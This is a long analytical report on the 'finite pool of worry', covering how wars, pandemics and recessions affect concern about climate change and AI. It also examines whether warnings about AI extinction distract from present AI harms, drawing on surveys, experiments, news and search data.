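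The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the war changed anyone's mind. A simpler explanation is that some people give high answers to both questions because they are anxious or tend to choose the ends of a scale. Only the people who rated the war's impact at 10 stood out, which fits this explanation. Among those who rated it from 6 to 9, just 40% were highly worried about the weather, a smaller share than in the least affected group. People in eastern Ukraine were also less worried than people in the west and centre, although the regions differ in many ways besides their exposure to the war.

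The question about weather also concerns a near and personal danger, drought or a storm in the next three years, which is particularly threatening to someone whose home or electricity supply the war has damaged. A person could fear such weather more because of the war without caring more about the climate of 2080. But the study does show that many people under extreme strain still say they worry about something else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a small, fixed pool of worry.

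After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people became more anxious about nuclear accidents and less anxious about global warming and unrelated hazards such as chemical food additives, according to research that Gregersen and colleagues cite. A drop in anxiety across such different hazards fits a finite pool of worry better than a change in politics or a loss of belief in global warming. But, like Weber's Argentine farmers, people may have rated the other hazards lower only because they looked minor next to the new one.

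### Why "top three" questions produce displacement

Some recent polls seem to contradict the panels. When Ipsos asked 40,000 people in 50 countries to choose their top three concerns, 52% picked wars and conflicts and 31% picked climate change, according to Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips*. The share picking climate change had fallen by between 6.5 and 10 percentage points since 2022 in France, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Spain and Germany. The Forest Stewardship Council, which presented the survey, described this as a fall in public concern.

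When a survey question asks people to pick three concerns, a new worry is very likely to lower the percentages for existing ones. If everyone picks three, the percentages for all concerns add up to 300. When war gains 20 points, the other concerns must lose a combined 20 points, regardless of how people feel about them.

Suppose Maria rates her worries out of 10. Rent and her mother's health insurance are each at 8, climate change is at 5 and war is at 3, so her top three are rent, insurance and climate change. Then a war breaks out and her worry about war rises to 9, while a hot summer raises her worry about climate change to 6. Her top three are now war, rent and insurance. None of her worries has shrunk, and their total has risen from 24 to 31, but a poll of her top three worries would show climate change dropping off the list.

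If one person in ten changes as Maria did and nobody else changes, the share of people choosing climate change falls by ten percentage points, as much as the largest fall in those five countries. Climate worry may actually have declined there, but only a survey in which people rate each concern separately could show it. The Californian question that Kahn and Kotchen used is even more restrictive because it allowed only one answer. The share choosing AI would fall in the same way in a poll that let voters name only two issues during a war or a recession.

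### The predator–prey model of European worries

This arithmetic also affects the study of 31 European countries by Marasco, Romano and Sotis, which seemed to show that economic worries prey on environmental ones. The data come from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In each round, it asked about 1,000 people per country for at most two important issues they were personally facing. The researchers sorted the answers into five issues and a leftover group for "other," "none" and "don't know," then converted them into shares that add up to 1. If *P*ᵢ is the share of issue *i*, the model they fitted is

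d*P*ᵢ/d*t* = *g*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ) − Σ *g*ₕ*P*ₕ*P*ᵢ,

where Σ adds up one term for every other issue *h*. Each issue has its own coefficient *g*, which changes over time. It is the rate at which ln(*P*ᵢ/*P*₀) is changing, where *P*₀ is the share of the leftover group. In other words, *g* is positive when an issue is gaining on the leftover group and negative when it is losing ground. In the equation, a positive *g*ₕ means that issue *h* pulls issue *i* down, and a negative *g*ₕ means that it lifts issue *i* up.

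The researchers calculated how much of the time each issue was on the receiving end of displacement or reinforcement, on average across the countries.

| Issue affected | Displaced by other issues | Reinforced by other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 60.6% of the time | 39.4% |
| Social issues | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Immigration | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Safety | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Economy | 38.3% | 61.7% |

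On these figures, worries about the environment, immigration and social issues mostly compete with one another, while worries about the economy and safety mostly reinforce each other. Worry about the economy gains at the expense of worry about immigration and social issues, as it does with the environment. The result for safety is close to an even split.

In these figures, the economy, terrorism and crime, and immigration each displace the environment 60.6% of the time. If these were real interactions, one would expect a recession and a terrorist attack to have different effects. The figures are identical because the researchers decide whether the economy displaces the environment mainly by the sign of the environment's coefficient, even though in the equation the economy affects the environment through the economy's coefficient.

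Suppose, for example, that over a year the economy's share falls from 60% to 50%, the environment's rises from 10% to 15%, and the leftover group grows from 30% to 35%. Then *g* is about −0.34 for the economy and 0.25 for the environment. By the researchers' rule, the economy is displacing the environment and the environment is reinforcing the economy, even though environmental worry grew and economic worry shrank that year. According to the equation, the environment is instead displacing the economy, and the economy is reinforcing the environment.

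Neither set of labels shows how one worry affects another in a person's mind. The equation follows from the definition of a share and holds for any set of shares that change smoothly and add up to 1, so the model's close fit to the data is not evidence for the model. The lopsided result for the economy and the environment mostly reflects a trend in which, for more than half of the period, economic worries fell relative to the leftover group and environmental worries rose relative to it. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that an economic crisis would lower concern about AI, or that alarm about AI would leave economic worries unaffected.

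### What the panels could have missed

The British and Norwegian panel surveys were conducted 14 and 12 months apart, respectively, so they could have missed a fall in climate worry that lasted a few weeks. The German data make such a fall less likely, at least in Germany, because climate worry there held steady from February to June 2020.

Averages can also hide a drop in worry among people who are already as worried as they can be. Suppose a fifth of the population is at that limit, and each loses half a point of climate worry in a crisis, while everyone else becomes more anxious and gains a tenth of a point. The average falls by only 0.02 points, which a survey would not detect. To find the people who lost worry, researchers would need to know each person's total worry before the crisis. Marasco, Romano and Sotis point out that this means measuring every source of worry over time, which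 is hardly feasible. Asking about a long list of common worries would be a reasonable substitute, and would show whether the people with the highest totals were the ones whose climate worry fell.

A crisis also has no control group. If climate worry was about to rise by 0.2 points in 2020 and the pandemic prevented this, a panel would show no change and researchers would conclude that nothing had been displaced. Comparing more and less affected people, as the Norwegian study did, helps only if the crisis affects their other worries differently. When everyone watches the same news, even people who say they are not afraid may worry less about other things.

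Climate change may also be harder to displace than AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because attitudes settle as a subject becomes familiar. This could help explain why its perceived seriousness fell around 2008 but held up in 2020. Most people have had much less time to form a view of extinction from AI, so their worry about it may be displaced more easily. A survey that asked the same Americans to rate their worry about AI, prices and war separately, before and after the war with Iran began, could test this directly.

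## Experiments that set one threat against another

Researchers can randomly remind some participants of a second threat and compare their answers with everyone else's. This provides the control group that a real crisis lacks, but reading a few sentences about a war is a far weaker stimulus than an actual war.

### A fuel tax, a pandemic and a war

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the political scientists Philipp Genschel, Julian Limberg and Laura Seelkopf surveyed more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries. They asked whether people supported taxes on fossil fuels for heating, transport and production. Just before the question, a control group read a neutral sentence and four other groups read different statements about climate change.

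| Statement before the question | Support for fuel taxes | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | about 28% | – |
| Climate change | about 40% | almost 12 points |
| Climate change, with distant and uncertain effects | about 37% | 9 points |
| Climate change and COVID-19 | about 30% | not significant |
| Climate change and Russian aggression | about 30% | borderline |

Mentioning either of the other crises removed about 10 of the 12 points. Each group had roughly 4,000 people, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Stressing that the effects of climate change might be far off or never come removed only 3 points, which is evidence against psychological distance being the main obstacle to support. The Geschwister Scholl Institute in Munich, where Seelkopf is a professor, describes the result as current crises distracting people.

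Distraction is a plausible explanation, but the researchers measured support for a tax, not attention or worry. They also had no group that read about the pandemic or the war alone. Reading about a second crisis cancelled a gain in support but did not push support below the control group's 28%. Some readers may also have taken the statements as a hint that climate change was less urgent, because they presented the second crisis in relation to it.

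The climate statement may also have raised support for the tax by giving people a reason for it, which the question did not give. Support rose substantially even among people who named climate change as one of their country's most pressing problems. They hardly needed reminding, but they may not have connected climate change with fuel taxes. A second topic could have obscured that connection.

An experiment in six European countries fits this explanation. Lindahl et al. (2026) gave every participant one of two reasons for the same policies, climate change or energy security, and average support did not differ between the two groups. The climate reason worked better among people who considered climate change the most important crisis, and worse among those who put the economy or immigration first. The 12-point gain may therefore come more from giving people a reason than from mentioning climate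 change.

The loss may not extend to other climate policies. In *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, Rinscheid and Koos describe a German experiment with 5,438 people, also from 2022. They found that the economic consequences of the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate measures.

### Does worry run out or spread?

Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, tested the finite pool of worry against affect generalisation. They point out that the experiment with Argentine farmers, the main early evidence for a finite pool, had only 14 participants.

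Two experiments in May 2021 each involved about 400 British adults. Half the participants read a bleak text about the future of the pandemic and wrote what worried them most about it. The other half read about the history of doors and wrote about what they would look for in a new door. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pandemic text raised average anxiety from 36 to 47 in one experiment and from 32 to 47 in the other.

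Participants then said how much of a possible £10 bonus they would give to charity. Those who had read about COVID-19 should have given less if worry is limited, and more if it spreads. They gave 5 pence more to an environmental charity (95% interval from −56 to 65 pence) and 21 pence more to a charity for refugees (−45 to 87 pence). Neither difference was significant. Their intentions to help the environment or refugees did not change either.

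These results rule out large effects in either direction, but not an effect of around *d* = 0.2. The two processes may also have cancelled each other out. Since the experiments took place during the pandemic, even the people who read about doors already had COVID-19 on their minds. Ekinci and Van Lange found that people who felt closer to the pandemic gave more to both charities, which fits affect generalisation. But this is a correlation, and people who are easily moved by suffering might both feel closer to the pandemic and give more.

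In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) found signs of both processes in the same data. In April 2020 they randomly gave 3,203 Americans a short survey about either COVID-19 or climate change. At the end, 800 of them ticked which of six kinds of government-funded research they supported, three on pandemics and three on climate change. People given the climate survey supported an average of 1.00 climate options, compared with 0.61 among those given the COVID-19 survey. Support for pandemic research showed the opposite pattern, averaging 1.45 options in the climate survey and 1.72 in the COVID-19 survey.

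Yet people who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research (*r* = 0.41, after adjustment for political orientation). Both findings can be true, because people who favour public research in general can support more of everything even if the survey's topic shifts everyone's answers. There was no control group that took a survey on an unrelated subject, so it is unclear whether questions about the virus lowered support for climate research or questions about the climate raised it.

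*Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* measured how much of a threat people saw in COVID-19. A reminder of terrorism slightly lowered that perceived threat, but the reminder also played down COVID-19, so people may simply have believed what they read.

### How support can fall while concern holds steady

In the British panel, Evensen and colleagues found that the pandemic barely changed how serious people thought climate change was. The fuel tax experiment doesn't contradict this, because supporting a costly policy takes more than worry. Suppose a person supports a measure when

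*N* = *a* × *w* × *e* − *c*

is greater than zero. Here *w* is worry about the threat, *e* is the share of the threat that the measure would remove, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much the threat is on the person's mind when answering. The cost *c* includes whatever else the money could pay for.

Suppose Maria's worry about AI is 6 and she thinks a safety inspectorate, paid for by a tax on chatbot subscriptions, would halve the danger. If AI is fully on her mind (*a* = 1) and the cost to her is 2 (*c* = 2), then *N* = 1 × 6 × 0.5 − 2 = 1, and she supports the tax. A pollster then mentions a war. If the war draws her attention away from AI, so that *a* falls to 0.6, *N* drops to −0.2. If it instead makes her think of better uses for the money, so that *c* rises to 3.5, *N* drops to −0.5. In both cases she opposes the tax, although her worry about AI is still 6. If the tax had cost her only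 0.5, she would have supported it even with *a* at 0.6.

Genschel, Limberg and Seelkopf checked whether cost explained their result. If it did, the war should have reduced support for a fuel tax more than COVID-19 did, especially among poorer people, because the war had pushed up energy prices. They found neither pattern. This favours a fall in *a* as the explanation, although both crises could also have made people want to spend public money on something else. In a later part of the survey, people tended to treat climate change, COVID-19 and the invasion as highly important, with none clearly more important than the others.

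Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change*, measured both concern about climate change and support for action on it. Some participants read an opinion article of about 225 words arguing that climate change would have to "take a back seat" while the economy recovered. In two experiments, with 560 and 803 Americans, these participants supported climate action less than a control group that read nothing. Their concern was significantly lower only in the second experiment (*p* = 0.021, against 0.058 in the first).

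In the second experiment, another group read the article with a rebuttal and a warning about manipulative arguments. Their concern was close to the control group's, but their support remained lower (*p* = 0.043). People can apparently regain their concern and still accept that action should wait.

These effects were small, explaining about 1% of the variance in support, and fragile. The fall in support in the second experiment was significant only after adjustment for political orientation, belief in climate change and concern about COVID-19. An earlier version of the study, which Ecker and colleagues regard as a failed experiment, found no effect. The article also argued openly for delay, so it tested persuasion more than distraction. An article with the opposite message, that the response to COVID-19 showed the world could tackle climate change, had no detectable effect.

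If the same mechanism applies to AI, a war or recession would first weaken support for safety measures with a visible cost, while stated concern and support for low-cost rules would change less. No experiment described here has tested this.

### The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of AI companies fear the opposite displacement, that warnings about a distant catastrophe will draw attention away from harms that already exist. In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned publicly about AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems.

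The journal *Nature* made the same case that summer in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry." The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that the public should focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype."

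The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature*, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). The later version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.

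Price concludes that those who want to set the risk aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than those who want to take it seriously. He considers the objection that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

His argument is a good reason not to dismiss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether talking about extinction draws attention away from bias or fraud. The rule also covers only whether a risk deserves some attention, not how much. On that question, Price says only that regulators need to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. Brauner and Chan add in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023) that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction, in which case the two causes compete less than the critics fear.

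### What headlines about extinction do to views of present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public with three preregistered online experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

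Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were all about existential threats from AI, another's about immediate harms and a third's about benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. A control group saw no headlines.

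Three kinds of rating bear on the claim:

- *Capability* is how likely people think it is that AI will cause an outcome, or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood* is how probable they think the outcome is within the next ten years.
- *Impact* is how significant they think it would be if it happened.

After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the capability question might be mixing likelihood with impact. So they asked about each separately in Study 2, and used all three ratings in Study 3.

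The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the studies. If none were true, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers also adjusted their *p*-values for the number of tests. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings, in points on each scale.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
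| Existential risks: capability | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Immediate harms: capability | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms: capability | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
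| Immediate harms: likelihood | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate harms rose in six of the seven estimates, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The only estimate that remained significant after adjustment was an increase in Study 1. This pattern fits affect generalisation better than a finite pool of worry, although the evidence for a rise is weak in the larger Study 3.

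The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Its adjusted *p*-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off, so the result deserves more weight than the label "not significant" suggests. But Study 3 found a small rise. Its estimate and *p*-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points.

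Study 3 differed from Study 2 in its participants and rating procedure, so a modest effect on perceived impact in some populations remains possible. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement per category. In Study 3, everyone was American and rated all the statements.

People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two as about equal. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes participants as "much more worried about present risks." The three ratings support this only indirectly, since none of them measures worry. Someone may think job losses far more likely than extinction and still find extinction more frightening.

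The experiment also measured only the immediate effect of a single set of headlines, so it can't show what years of coverage would do. People rated each danger separately, so the ratings don't show which one they would put first.

To explain why extinction ranks low, we would want to know whether, conversely, news about bias and job losses makes people less concerned about extinction, since the effect may not be the same in both directions. The group that saw only immediate harms could help answer this, but the regression estimates in the article's main text cover only the existential headlines.

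### Distraction of journalists, funders and legislators

Much of the criticism from *Nature* and others is about institutions, not public opinion. Newspapers have limited pages, foundations have fixed budgets and legislatures have limited time for hearings. Extinction could take up more of all three even if every citizen remained just as concerned about biased software. Conversely, legislators may act on present harms even if the public is thinking about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open the question of effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

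Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the institutional argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk does so by increasing investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems.

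Swoboda and colleagues doubt each step. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the warnings and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The researchers point out that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. These examples show that distraction is not inevitable, but a few chosen cases can't establish how common it is. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the debate because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

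They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do a lot for fairness but nothing to prevent an AI system from escaping control, so a regulator with limited staff would have to choose which problem to work on.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He now thinks distraction has not occurred in either people's opinions or the coalitions that try to influence policy. He also thinks campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His view is an informed judgement, and testing it would require records of news coverage, grants and legislation.

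## News, searches, interviews and the history of nuclear fear

Surveys and experiments record what people say when a researcher asks. Front pages, social media posts and internet searches are better sources for studying displaced attention because they show what people pay attention to unprompted. They reveal little about why someone stays silent about a threat, for which interviews and the history of the nuclear arms race are more useful.

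### How issues rise and fall

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to many domestic problems follows a cycle. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reprints much of his essay, which describes five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can soon solve the problem.
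3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot and require sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress thoughts about the problem, and some get bored. By then a newer issue has usually reached stage two.
5. The problem drops out of the centre of attention but sometimes returns to it.

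Stage four includes both avoidance and displacement. Downs thought most people feel some mixture of discouragement, threat and boredom, so a graph showing a drop in attention can't show which of these caused it.

He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. The risk of extinction from AI fits only partly. Companies and users benefit from AI, and the harm has not yet happened to anyone. But AI keeps producing news, which may delay stage four.

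A short burst of attention can still have lasting effects. Downs pointed out that institutions founded at the peak of attention usually survive its decline, and that problems that have gone through the cycle get more attention afterwards than they did before stage two. Attention to the environment, his main example, has risen and fallen many times since 1972, but the long-term trend is upwards.

Downs treated competition from newer issues as one cause of decline among several. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made it the central one. A network newscast of the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* for seven or eight. Even when survey respondents can name as many important issues as they like, they name four or five at most on average. In Zhu's model, the share of people who call an issue the most important problem changes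 by

Δ*P* = *b* Σ (*M* × *Q*ᵢ) − *c* Σ (*N*ᵢ × *P*).

*M* is the number of news stories about the issue, and *P* is the percentage of people who name it. *N*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the same quantities for each competing issue *i*. All four are from the previous period. The first term represents people whom the coverage wins over from other issues, and the second represents people lost to those issues.

Suppose 10% of people name AI and 40% name a war, and both *b* and *c* are 0.002. In a week with 5 stories about AI and 50 about the war, AI gains 0.4 points and loses 1.0, a net fall of 0.6. If only 2% had named AI at the start, it would have lost only 0.2 points, for a net gain of 0.2. In this model, a crisis takes few points from an issue that few people name, so if AI already ranked low before the crisis, the crisis can't be the main reason it ranks low.

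Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession from June 1990 to April 1991. News about the deficit drew people's attention away from the war (coefficient 0.53), and news about the war drew it away from the deficit (0.47). But coverage of either issue increased the share of people naming the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about how the war and the deficit would affect the economy.

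Zhu had only 16 polls and drew straight lines between them to get 48 weekly data points, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The polls also asked people to name the most important problem, so a rise in one answer had to lower others. As Zhu acknowledged, totals for the whole population can't show that individuals switched from one issue to another. A later analysis by Winson Peng and Zhu covered about 60 years of the American public agenda and again found that competition between issues was more common than cooperation or coexistence, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*.

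Whether two issues compete for attention may depend on how closely people connect them. The media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre studied 30 years of television news and found that economic and war news crowded out environmental news in times of crisis. But on Swedish public television's main news programme between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one environmental problem coincided with more coverage of others. However, after the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, even though both were part of the same story. Both were targets for blame, so focusing on one could make the other seem less responsible.

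### Climate change loses the news to COVID-19

The pandemic greatly reduced attention to climate change in Switzerland. *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021) used more than a million items from 34 Swiss news outlets and tweets from nearly 300,000 Swiss users. The researchers used data from the months up to January 2020 to estimate how much attention climate change would have received without the pandemic. News coverage of climate change was 46% lower than estimated, and the number of tweets about it was 55% lower. Activists tried to connect the two subjects, and 11% of climate tweets in 2020 mentioned COVID-19, but only 0.5% of tweets about COVID-19 mentioned the climate.

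These figures probably overstate the displacement. The months used for the estimate included the school strikes, a national election and Greta Thunberg's visit to Switzerland, so attention might have fallen anyway. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that people shared 80% less climate content on American Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again, so a disaster could apparently still draw people's attention back to climate change for a short time.

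Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh looked for a fall in worry by analysing nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The number of climate tweets fell even though Twitter had more daily users and the United States had more wildfires and Atlantic hurricanes. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that the results support the idea of a finite pool of worry.

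The fall in fear could also come from a change in who was tweeting. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who tweet equally often about the climate, 60 are alarmed members of the public and 40 are scientists and officials. Half of the alarmed people's tweets express fear, compared with 10% of the scientists' and officials' tweets, so 34% of all the tweets are fearful. If half of the alarmed people switch to tweeting about the virus, the share falls to 27%, although nobody has become less afraid of climate change. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out. The surveys by Sisco and colleagues are better evidence about worry because they asked people about it, and they found that attention fell but worry did not.

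A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), controlled for media coverage, disasters and the 2020 election. The link between the pandemic's severity and the tone of climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened in 2021 and 2022. That could mean the virus displaced other subjects mainly while it was new, though people may also have worried less about it by 2021.

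### What people search for about AI

Critics of AI companies feared that talk of extinction from AI would draw journalists, funders and legislators away from present harms. Interest in the subject rose quickly in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a public statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and company heads. If the critics were right, attention to present harms and funding for work on them should have fallen in the following months.

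Most of the available records show no such loss. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk.

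A regression on Google searches since January 2022, adjusted for interest in AI generally, estimates how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. Ten of the estimates are indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender, who has criticised talk of extinction, rose by 0.4. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

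Neither set of results establishes a cause. A lawsuit or a new chatbot could affect several kinds of search at once, and "copyright" covers far more than AI. Funding for work on present harms might also have grown faster if nobody had warned of extinction. The records end in late 2023, so they would not show a slower shift, but they make a large and immediate loss unlikely.

The same warnings don't seem to have led many people to search for information about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. The researchers, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, conclude that people respond to AI harms they can imagine happening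 to their own families.

The timing fits that conclusion, but one jump in a graph is weak evidence for it. "AI extinction" is also an expert's phrase, and someone frightened by a headline might instead search for "will AI kill us" or the name of the person who gave the warning. Low search volume could mean that people are bored, that they already believe the warning, or that they don't want to know more. Still, news about a present harm apparently led people to look up regulation in general, so such stories may draw attention to safety rules even if they don't draw attention to extinction.

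In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason, given by 39% of those who avoided it, was its effect on their mood, and 20% said there was nothing they could do with the information. The institute's *Digital News Report 2026* describes greater volatility this year, with anxiety, disengagement and cynicism among the public's responses. People who avoid the news may miss warnings about AI without having any particular fear of the subject, for example because they stopped reading the news over a war.

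### A town that knew and rarely spoke

The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000–2001 in a rural Norwegian community, which she called Bygdaby in *Living in Denial* (2011). Snow came late that year. The ski resort depended on artificial snow, and the lake ice was too thin for fishing. Residents noticed, and many connected the weather with climate change, but they rarely discussed the subject beyond small talk, and it played almost no part in local politics.

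Norgaard found that the subject of climate change made people feel afraid, helpless and guilty. It also threatened their view of themselves as decent people in a country that cared about nature, because Norway's wealth came partly from selling oil. This resembles the individual avoidance that psychologists describe, but Norgaard mainly argues that people learn from one another what to pay attention to, feel and talk about. In Bygdaby, people expected one another to stay in control of their emotions. Teachers felt they should give their pupils hope, and public meetings were for practical local matters. Someone who brought up climate change at the wrong moment would have broken a social rule.

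Norgaard calls this "socially organised denial," but this report uses the term avoidance because the residents did not deny the facts. If fear alone had kept people silent, they should have avoided the subject in private interviews too. Many of them told her about their unease once she asked, which suggests that the setting mattered and favours the social explanation.

But Norgaard studied mainly one place during one winter, and people are quiet about many problems they see no way of solving locally. Silence about something less frightening, such as national pension costs, might have looked much the same. Comparing how often people discuss several distant problems, some frightening and some dull, would show whether fear or guilt adds to the silence.

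If a similar norm exists for AI, private concern could be widespread and still have little political effect. Maria might worry about extinction but never mention it at work because nobody else does. Her colleagues might be silent for the same reason, and each would assume from the others' silence that they were not worried. A more frightening warning would do little to change this, but it might help if a few colleagues raised the subject openly.

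### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

A one-sentence public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called on the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI, as it does with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. David Moss and colleagues studied the reasons for disagreement in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. They asked another 1,101 Americans, recruited online, whether they agreed and why, then coded the comments of the 342 who rejected the statement.

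| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

People could give more than one reason, and 7.9% said both that other priorities matter more and that AI is not a threat yet, so about half gave at least one of those two reasons (36 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%). Between 23% and 39% expressed some form of disbelief, such as the view that humans will stay in control. None of the categories is avoidance. The closest comments came from a few people who disliked what one called "the fearful/pessimistic approach," and the researchers counted those under benefits.

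These answers suggest disbelief and deliberate prioritisation more than avoidance. But they come only from the 342 people who were willing to write down why they disagreed, so the survey was unlikely to detect avoidance. People who accept the threat but avoid thinking about it would be more likely to agree with the statement, choose "don't know," or close a survey about extinction before finishing it.

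Even within this group, some reasons could be psychological defences. Terror management theory predicts that people will push a deadly threat into the distant future, which they could do by answering "not yet". But people could also have sincerely doubted in 2023 that the threat was near. One respondent's reason was that Siri had failed to take dictation. Sincere doubters should change their minds as AI becomes more capable, while people defending themselves should keep finding new reasons to think the threat is distant. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey and showing half the participants recent examples of what AI can do.

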